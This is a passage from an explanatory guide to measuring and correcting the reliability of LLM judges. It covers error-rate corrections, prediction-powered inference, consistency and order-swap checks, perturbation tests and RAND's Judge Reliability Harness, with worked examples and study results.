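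Lee and colleagues provide a Python implementation that calculates the interval from a formula instead. It adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples. For judge A, it gives an interval of 0 to 18.9%, almost the same as the result of the simpler calculation above.

They also propose a way to decide how many items of each class to label. The team first labels a pilot set, for example ten items of each class, and estimates the judge's error rates. It then aims for this ratio:

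m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

For judge A, the ratio is about 3.3, so 200 labels would be divided into roughly 153 harmless transcripts and 47 violations. The margin would be 8.3 points, compared with 9.8 for an even split. But nobody knows which transcripts are violations before reading them, so a team may have to take its violations from an older dataset. This is safe only if the judge catches violations as often in the older dataset as in the current one.

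In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whatever that value was. Intervals for the raw score almost never did, except when the true value was near the point where the judge's errors cancel out. Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

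The paper reports that about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1, but this applies to one unusual case. In that case, the judge has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and marks 30% of answers as correct, so the corrected score is exactly 0 and the code cuts off the part of the interval below 0. Even then, the paper's formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 items split evenly. If the judge marks half the answers as correct, the width is 0.21. Teams should calculate the width for their own judge instead of relying on the figure of 200.

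### When the judge is too weak to help

The team could also skip the correction and have people read a random sample of the new transcripts. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches for the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the judge can process unlimited transcripts, the corrected judge gives the more precise estimate only when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

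No judge with q below about 0.85 can meet this condition. A judge with q = 0.9 meets it only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, which excludes most rare behaviours. Lee and colleagues report in a poster at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough yet, although the stronger ones came closer.

If the true rate is 8.3%, people who read 100 random transcripts from the new batch would estimate it to within about 5.4 points, half the margin of Judge A's corrected score. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes more sense when the team already has labels from earlier work and can't collect new ones.

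AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study from the National University of Singapore that shows how weak a judge can be on a realistic task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether the feedback was valid. They recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time (sensitivity) but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time (specificity). Because most of the feedback was valid, raw agreement hid the low specificity. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

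A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 has a J of 0.21, so the correction multiplies any error in the raw rate by almost five. Such a judge would pass 93.9% of the feedback from a model that is right 90% of the time and 89.7% from one that is right 70% of the time, shrinking a real gap of 20 points to about 4. With 100 random calibration items and 1,000 judged ones, the corrected estimate for the better model would have a margin of error of about 23 points, compared with 6 points if people read 100 items and no judge were used.

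*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tries to correct for judges' errors by combining 14 judges. A majority vote reduced the worst error in a model's estimated quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges approve almost everything. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges flagged it reduced the worst error to 2.8%. A regression that models each judge's sensitivity and specificity reduced it to 1.2%, after people had spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from five models. The test is small, since people labelled feedback from only six models in total, and the threshold of four may not suit other tasks. The code and data are public.

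### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If people labelled a random sample of the same transcripts, their labels are also direct evidence about the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the raw rate. Judge A raised 8 false alarms and missed 6 violations in 100 transcripts, so it overstated the rate by 2 points, and PPI lowers the raw rate from 15% to 13%.

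A later version, PPI++, starts from the rate that people found and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

θ̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled items − judge's rate on labelled items)

It chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. The weight is high for a good judge and near 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. For judge A, λ is about 0.51, so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.51 × (0.15 − 0.22), or about 16%.

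| Method | Estimated violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | 15% | 13% to 17% |
| Human labels only | 20% | 12% to 28% |
| PPI | 13% | 5% to 21% |
| PPI++ | 16% | 10% to 23% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8% | 0 to 19% |

These estimates differ because the judge flagged 22% of the labelled transcripts but only 15% of the others. If the team drew the 100 labelled transcripts at random from the same pool, the gap is probably due to chance, and PPI++ makes the best use of the data. If the 100 came from an earlier batch with more violations, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be unbiased. The human rate of 20% would describe only the earlier batch, and PPI would subtract 2 points when judge A overstates a true rate of 8.3% by 6.7 points.

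Much of the disagreement over which method is better comes from this difference in sampling. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume a random calibration set and prove that PPI then has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats chance. They also prove that with yes-or-no labels, no standard method can do better than PPI++ in large samples. In their simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. They have released code for comparing the methods.

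They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added nothing, even with the best correction.

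Lee and colleagues accept that PPI can have lower variance, but argue that calibration sets often contain a different mix of items from the test data because teams label them in advance and reuse them. They simulated this by fixing the true score at 50% in the test set and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. PPI became biased as the calibration set's true score moved away from 50%, but Rogan-Gladen did not. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

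### When the error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle a change in how common violations are, but only if the judge still catches the same share of them and raises false alarms on the same share of harmless transcripts. This assumption fails if the new violations are subtler than those in the calibration set, or if more of the harmless transcripts contain refusals that quote the dangerous request. If judge A's false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 13%, the true violation rate behind its reported 15% would be 3.5% rather than 8.3%.

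Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups of items, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group's score and averaging the results. This works if the team knows which feature affects the judge and has enough labels in every group.

The assumption is especially risky when a team calibrates a judge on one model's responses and applies the correction to another's. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen under each method, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

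| Method | Biology (true gap +4.8) | Maths (true gap +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

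In biology, the correction made a wrong result much worse. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, so its error rates on Qwen didn't apply to Gemma, and dividing by a low J magnified the mismatch. With the same number of labels as the shared calibration, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, and its interval excluded the true value. PPI++ can't avoid the problem by sharing calibration data either, because Fiedler shows that to stay unbiased it would have to set λ to 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

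Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. In biology, the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13, a clear sign that the models should not share a calibration. In maths, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The check can therefore rule out shared calibration but cannot prove that it is safe. It also needs labels for every model, which means doing much of the labelling that sharing would avoid. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses judge verdicts to test whether one model is more accurate than another, and it also has to assume that the judge is equally accurate for both.

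### Auditing the correction for each model

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build a check of this kind into the method itself. Their open-source package, cje-eval, works with graded scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts:

1. Collect reference labels for a small share of one model's responses, and fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels. The curve can also take account of response length, which helps with judges that favour long answers.
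2. Score the responses of every model with the judge, and convert the scores with the curve.
3. Calculate intervals that include the uncertainty in the curve.
4. Collect a few reference labels for each other model, and test whether the average difference between these labels and the converted scores is zero.
5. If it is not, fit a new curve for that model or don't report a score for it.

The method was tested on five configurations using 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. With reference labels for 5% of the responses, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly and cost 14 times less than labelling every response. Over 50 runs, confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The curve overestimated the score of one configuration, designed to give unhelpful answers, by 0.31, and the audit detected this error.

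The reference labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, but not that it can replace people. The unhelpful configuration was also an easy case. With 50 audit labels and a typical error of 0.3 per response on a scale from 0 to 1, the audit would miss a bias of 0.08 about half the time, and a bias of that size could easily be larger than the difference between two models. The audit also tests only the average error, so a judge that is too harsh on some responses and too lenient on others can pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing the errors at different score levels to catch such cases, but this requires more labels.

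## Tests that need no human labels

Every correction method above needs human labels, which a team may not have when it first chooses a judge. The judge's own verdicts can still reveal some errors, because two contradictory verdicts on the same transcript can't both be right. If two runs of a judge give different yes-or-no verdicts on 10% of transcripts, one run is wrong each time, so the average error rate across the two runs is at least 5% (assuming each transcript has one correct label). These tests can disqualify a judge but can't show that it is right, since a judge that marks every transcript as a pass never contradicts itself.

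### Repeated runs

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same items again under the same settings. Suppose the team runs its judge three times on 100 transcripts. The judge flags 4 transcripts in all three runs, 2 in two runs, 8 in only one run, and the other 86 in none. If the team counts how many verdicts match the most common verdict for each transcript, the total is 290 of 300, or 97%. Agreement is this high even though the judge flagged only 4 transcripts consistently, out of 14 that it flagged at least once.

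Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement between the three runs by treating each run as a rater. Two runs disagree on 6.7% of transcripts on average. Because 24 of the 300 verdicts are flags, two verdicts drawn at random would disagree 14.8% of the time. Test-retest reliability is therefore 1 − 0.067 / 0.148, or about 0.55.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses the simpler measure, the share of ratings that match the most common one. It tests 12 judges, each of which rated every response ten times. Ratings changed between runs. They were also concentrated near the top of the scale, which inflates this share.

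*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. The judges decided whether summaries in SummaC were factually consistent with their source articles and compared chatbot conversations in MT-Bench. The accuracy columns show balanced accuracy against SummaC's human labels.

| Judge | Test-retest, SummaC | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
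|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most stable of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but their evidence is weak. For all three judges, accuracy without sampling is within about one standard deviation of the accuracy of a single sampled run. It is clearly lower only when compared with the majority vote, which takes three runs instead of one.

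With sampling turned off, or the temperature set to 0, a model always chooses the most probable next word, but repeated runs often still differ. A server processes many requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Providers can also change the model or its software without changing the model's name.

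The team also has to switch off response caching before it repeats a run. Many evaluation libraries save each response and return the saved copy when they receive the same request again. The second run would then contain the same responses as the first, and the judge would appear perfectly reliable. Norman and colleagues disabled caching in their repeated runs for this reason, even though they used temperature 0. Model providers' prompt caching is harmless, because the model still generates a new answer.

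### Swapping the order of two responses

For a pairwise judge, the team can present each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. If the judge can't declare a tie, each pair has three possible outcomes: the same response wins both times, the first slot wins both times, or the second slot wins both times. Write f1 for the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice, and f2 for the share on which the second slot wins twice. The verdict then depends on the order in f1 + f2 of the pairs:

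flip rate = f1 + f2

Position bias measures how far the judge's overall use of the first slot departs from one half. On the remaining 1 − f1 − f2 of pairs, the winning response is in the first slot exactly once, so half of those verdicts go to the first slot:

share of verdicts for the first slot = f1 + (1 − f1 − f2) / 2 = 1/2 + (f1 − f2) / 2

position bias = |f1 − f2| / 2

Errors in opposite directions therefore add up in the flip rate but cancel out in the position bias.

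| Judge | f1 | f2 | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes favours the first slot | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others | 15% | 15% | 30% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |

A tool that reports only position bias would give a perfect score to a judge that decides by coin toss. Repeated runs would show that this judge is inconsistent, but they would not catch a judge that always picks the first answer, which is useless despite a test-retest reliability of 1. Tools should therefore report flip rate, position bias and test-retest reliability together.

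An erratic judge would change some verdicts even if the order stayed the same, so a flip doesn't always mean that order affected the verdict. To separate the two causes, the team can run each order more than once and measure how often the verdict changes without a swap. If it changes on 10% of pairs without a swap and on 30% with one, order accounts for the other 20 percentage points.

Ties add another possibility, because a judge may pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, separate these cases. They wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, so the right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts that wrongly pick a winner is then:

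false preferences = same answer wins twice + same slot wins twice + ½ × (winner in one order only)

| Judge | False preferences | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | Winner in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 2 pairs | 58 pairs | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 27 pairs | 32 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26% | 0 | 5 pairs | 21 pairs |

The first two judges have almost the same overall rate but different problems. Llama nearly always chose by slot, while Qwen2.5 14B consistently preferred one of the answers in almost half the pairs. Those preferences may not be faults, because two answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in clarity or style.

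### Identical responses

That ambiguity disappears if the two responses are identical, because a judge then has no reason to prefer either. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical responses "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They tested two judges using 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that supplies a better and a worse answer to each question. They tested each judge with a neutral prompt and with a strict one, which included instructions to pick a winner only if the difference in quality was large enough to matter.

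All four combinations of judge and prompt declared a tie on all 102 identical pairs. The researchers then tested whether the same combinations picked the better of two different answers, counting a tie as a failure. This second test needs labels, which the benchmark provides. To pass, a judge needed a 95% lower bound of at least 75% on its accuracy.

| Judge and prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Result |
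|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Pass |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | Miss |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Pass |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | Miss |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 declared a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons, up from one with the neutral prompt. Its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, so the strict prompt might still suit a team that can send ties to a person. Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by only half a point and may still be useful, though the test did not establish this. A judge that always declares a tie would pass the identical-response test.

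gpt-oss-120b had the opposite result when the researchers gave it the same questions with the neutral prompt. It passed the usefulness test but preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 pairs. That is only 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 6%, above the researchers' 5% limit. Even if a judge shows no false preferences, a test needs at least 59 pairs to establish with 95% confidence that the judge's true rate is below 5%.

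Blank responses need a separate count. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs that contained text, but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only responses. Combining the two groups would give a false preference rate of 67%, although the judge made no errors on the pairs with text. The team should also count unreadable verdicts, which requires no labels either. Another judge in the study wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the parser did not accept, so the researchers did not score that judge.

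### Cycles

Order swaps and identical responses test one pair at a time, while transitivity tests compare three or more responses. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its verdicts form a cycle, and at least one of them must be wrong if the responses have a true order of quality. Three comparisons without ties have eight possible combinations of verdicts, two of which are cycles, so a judge that decided each comparison by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

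In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on four criteria. They looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one. They conclude that the low average hides unreliable verdicts on particular articles.

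Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because each article's eight summaries make 56 triples. On coherence, Llama 3.1 70B produced about one cycle for every two articles. If these cycles had been scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have had at least one, close to the observed 33%. Mistral Small's results support the researchers' conclusion better. Its cycles would have affected about 90% of articles if scattered at random, but they affected only half. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, more than coin tosses would produce on average.

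Position bias can make a judge look more transitive than it is. If the software always shows the lower-numbered summary first, a judge that always picks the first one will rank the summaries in numerical order, with no cycles. A team that checks for cycles should therefore run each pair in both orders. The study's 40,320 comparisons are just enough to compare each pair three times per judge and criterion, leaving none for a full set of swapped pairs.

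*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts contradictions among ties, such as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. This can be reasonable if a tie means "too close to call", since two small differences may add up to a noticeable one. The paper also describes conflicts in which a response scores lower than its rival but wins the direct comparison. Scoring and comparing use different prompts, which makes them different judges, so such a conflict shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

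Unlike counting cycles, Gupta and Kumar's second method, conformal prediction, needs human labels. It uses a calibration set with human scores to turn each judge score into a range that contains the human score at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. If a margin of two points achieves this, a judge score of 5 becomes a range of 3 to 5, and a score of 3 becomes 1 to 5. The researchers treat a wide range as a warning that the text is hard to judge. For a given judge and criterion, though, the width depends only on the score and the margin, so two texts that score 3 get the same warning. The correlation between width and actual error was 0.58 across all the data, but only −0.01 to 0.34 within individual criteria.

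### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies it to judges that give ratings, with public code. The responses take the place of students, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of exam questions. The researchers made three altered versions of each prompt, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, and fitted this model:

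P(score of k or more) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βk)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, as estimated from the judge's scores. The threshold βk is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply its scores separate good responses from bad ones. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but θ is the same for all versions. The first phase of the method then uses two measures, neither of which needs human labels:

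- **Prompt consistency (C_V)** is based on how much θ varies among responses with the same score. The researchers calculate this spread for each prompt version, then divide its standard deviation across versions by its mean. They accept values up to 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability (ρ)** is the variance of the estimated θ values, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values of at least 0.70.

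None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four SummEval criteria but failed on coherence, with a C_V of 0.29. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's C_V for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.01. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria.

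The two measures miss some problems. If a typo lowered every score by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together and C_V would not change. A team can catch this by also comparing the average score under each prompt version. The θ values also come from the judge's own scores, so a high ρ means only that the judge separates responses consistently. Judges that rated images had a ρ between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings. The method doesn't yet cover pairwise judges.

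### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

The best evidence that consistency can predict accuracy comes from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They gave 13 models 650 questions with six answers each, and had them compare every pair of answers in both orders. They measured inconsistency by the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts and by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. More consistent models also tended to do better on two benchmarks with labels, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89.

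The two measures overlap, because every contradictory pair requires at least one change. Human judges in the same study contradicted themselves on 33% of the difficult pairs, or about 5 of 15 per question. Their judgments needed 6.5 changes per question, so most of the changes were for pairs that the first measure had already counted.

A correlation across 13 models of very different ability is also little help in choosing between two prompts for the same model. In a small test by Usami and colleagues, a strict prompt reduced Qwen2.5 32B's false preferences between equally good answers from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the model picked the better answer in only 50% of comparisons, down from 94%.

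Agreement between judges has the same weakness, because models can make the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three LLM judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, the judges had an alpha of 0.41 with one another, while the annotators had only 0.09. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers take this as a warning against replacing people with LLM judges, but human scores this inconsistent are also a poor standard for testing judges. Even a judge that scored every answer correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three such annotators.

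## Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, the tester edits an item so that the right response is clear beforehand, then checks whether the judge gives it. The edit establishes what the verdict should be, which consistency checks cannot do, and the test does not require a full set of human labels.

Some edits should change the verdict. If the transcript team takes a conversation in which a model refused to help a burglar open a lock, and replaces the refusal with working instructions, a judge that passed the original should flag the new version. Other edits should make no difference, such as adding blank lines or rewording the refusal. Each family of edits gives its own measure:

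stability = share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same

responsiveness = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes as it should

A judge that never changes its verdict has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, while one that reverses its yes-or-no verdict after every edit has the opposite scores. Each judge's scores average 0.5, so a team needs to see the two numbers separately.

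### Forerunners

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented CALM, which tests judges for twelve biases, mostly with edits that should not change the verdict. In one test, a language model adds an invented book citation to an answer. In another, the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer one of the two answers. Each test used between 150 and 500 items. CALM's robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, so a judge that always picks the first answer could get a perfect score on the citation test.

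*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) inserted errors into answers and counted an error as detected if the judge lowered its score. With a plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 206 of 528 errors in long-form answers, Claude 3 Opus detected 140 and Llama 3 70B detected 108. The three judges detected 61 to 83 of the 91 coherence errors but only 7 to 18 of the 100 spelling mistakes. Not every miss is a fault, since a judge can reasonably ignore spelling if the rubric doesn't mention it. The models are also long out of date.

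### How the Judge Reliability Harness works

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues released in February 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, tests both families. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* lists four modes, for judges that give binary or ordinal verdicts on either free-text answers or agent transcripts (records of a model using tools over many steps). According to RAND's *User Guide*, a run works like this:

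1. The user supplies a dataset, a rubric and a configuration file. The harness renames the data columns to "request", "response" and "expected", where the last holds the target verdict. If the dataset has no such column, a judge can fill it in.
2. A language model writes new versions of sampled responses, following separate instructions for each test.
3. A validation model checks the new versions.
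4. A person can accept, reject or edit each item on a local web page while the harness is still producing more. If the user turns this review off, the harness accepts every item as it is.
5. The judge scores the items.
6. The harness compares the scores with the expected ones and saves a report. It can also draw a heatmap of scores by test and judge.

How independent the check in step 3 is depends on which models the user chooses. In the guide's sample configuration, GPT-4o-mini writes, validates and judges the items, so one blind spot could affect all three steps. A team should use a different model family for each role.

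The harness also identifies judges only by their model. If a team tests two prompts for the same model, the heatmap shows only the results from the last report it reads. If the team changes its rubric but keeps the same output folder, the harness reuses the old scores unless the user tells it to overwrite them.

### The tests

RAND's *Reliability Tests* describes what each test does:

| Test | What the harness does | Right response |
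|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites the response to contradict the original, with the same topic and tone | Verdict reverses |
| Layout (three tests) | Adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | No change |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the response | No change |
| Length (two tests) | Expands or condenses the response and keeps the facts | No change |
| Repeated sampling | Submits the same response several times | No change |
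| Synthetic ordinal | Writes a new response that deserves a chosen score | The chosen score |
| Agent violations | Edits an agent's messages so that they break the rubric | Fail |
| Agent positives | Keeps or lightly edits a transcript that satisfies the rubric | Pass |

The label flip doesn't always reverse the correct verdict, because the generator is told to invert factual claims without adding disclaimers. For example, if a response explains to a burglar how to open a lock, a flipped version that gets every step backwards is still an attempt to help. Whether that counts as a violation depends on the rubric, so a person should check these items.

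The sample configuration uses one seed and one repetition, so the judge gives only one verdict per item. Testing whether repeated verdicts match requires different settings.

For the synthetic ordinal test, the generator receives a few real examples and writes a response for each score level. A validation judge then checks that each response deserves its intended score.

The agent tests start from logs produced by Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes how a small group of models edits these logs. A planner reads the rubric and the agent's messages and chooses which messages to change. An editor rewrites them one at a time, using a running summary of the conversation. An optional verifier then confirms that the transcript breaks the rubric. For ordinal rubrics, the harness makes a separate version of the transcript for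 each score.

The editor can change only the agent's own messages, so the tool results still match the original messages. In the edited transcript, the agent might ask for one file and receive the contents of another. A judge could fail the transcript because of this mismatch without noticing the violation.

### RAND's experiment

Dev and colleagues tried the harness with four judges at a time on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety, HarmBench covers harmful requests, PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected ones on the first three benchmarks, averaged over the judges.

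| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Repeated sampling | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Synthetic ordinal | 68.0% | – | – |

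A heatmap breaks these averages down by judge, with one coloured cell for each combination of judge and test. The averages for each judge across all the tests were:

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Cost per accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | $0.0223 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | $0.0196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | $0.0080 |
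| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | $0.0010 |

The researchers concluded that no judge was reliable in every setting, that layout changes reduced reliability more than wording changes did, and that a cheap model could match or beat an expensive one.

Cost per accuracy point is the total cost of the run divided by the average accuracy in percentage points. The figures in the table also include AgentHarm. The metric mostly reflects price, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs more than 12 times as much per word as Llama 4 Maverick, while the best average accuracy on FORTRESS was only 1.24 times the worst. A free judge that guessed at random would have the best possible cost per accuracy point. A team would do better to decide what accuracy it needs and then pick the cheapest judge that reaches it.

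For the agent tests, Claude Opus 4.5 took the place of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each test had 16 transcripts.

| Judge | Violations caught | Good transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 93.75% of the good transcripts but caught only 68.75% of the violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most good transcripts. The best combination of three judges got 29 of the 32 transcripts right, the same number as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

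### How well the results support the conclusions

Most of the tests used 10 items, although the HarmBench scores are mostly multiples of one fifteenth, which implies 15. With 10 items, a single item can shift a heatmap cell by 10 points. If a judge gets 7 of the 10 right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%, so only a large colour difference between neighbouring cells is meaningful.

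The agent results are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals for violations (44% to 86%) and good transcripts (72% to 99%) overlap. It caught three fewer violations than each of the other judges. Even if it differed from one of them on only those three violations, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25.

The harness's default settings don't show this uncertainty well. To calculate an interval, the harness draws a random 10% of the items ten times, so with 10 items, each draw contains only one. A standard bootstrap draws as many items as the dataset contains, at least several hundred times.

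The harness's consistency tests have a scoring problem that a larger sample would not fix. They are meant to show whether a verdict stays the same after a neutral edit, but the *User Guide* says that the harness compares each verdict with the expected one. The expected verdict is the human consensus for HarmBench and the essay's human score for PERSUADE. If people gave an essay a 4 and a judge gives it a 3 both before and after every neutral edit, the judge is perfectly stable, but the harness scores it as wrong each time. The 37.5% for repeated sampling on PERSUADE may therefore reflect disagreement with the human scores rather than judges contradicting themselves on most essays.

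The revised abstract for ICLR, a machine learning conference, separates consistency from "discriminative accuracy", the ability to respond to changes in meaning. It defines consistency as "score stability", which the documented calculation doesn't measure. It also calls the experiments preliminary.

Repeated sampling uses unedited responses, so its scores are a rough baseline for the other tests. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score in 42.5% of cases across the three layout tests, compared with 37.5% for unedited essays, so there is no sign that changing the layout reduced accuracy. But average accuracy with altered layout was 5 points below the baseline on FORTRESS and 13 points below it on HarmBench.

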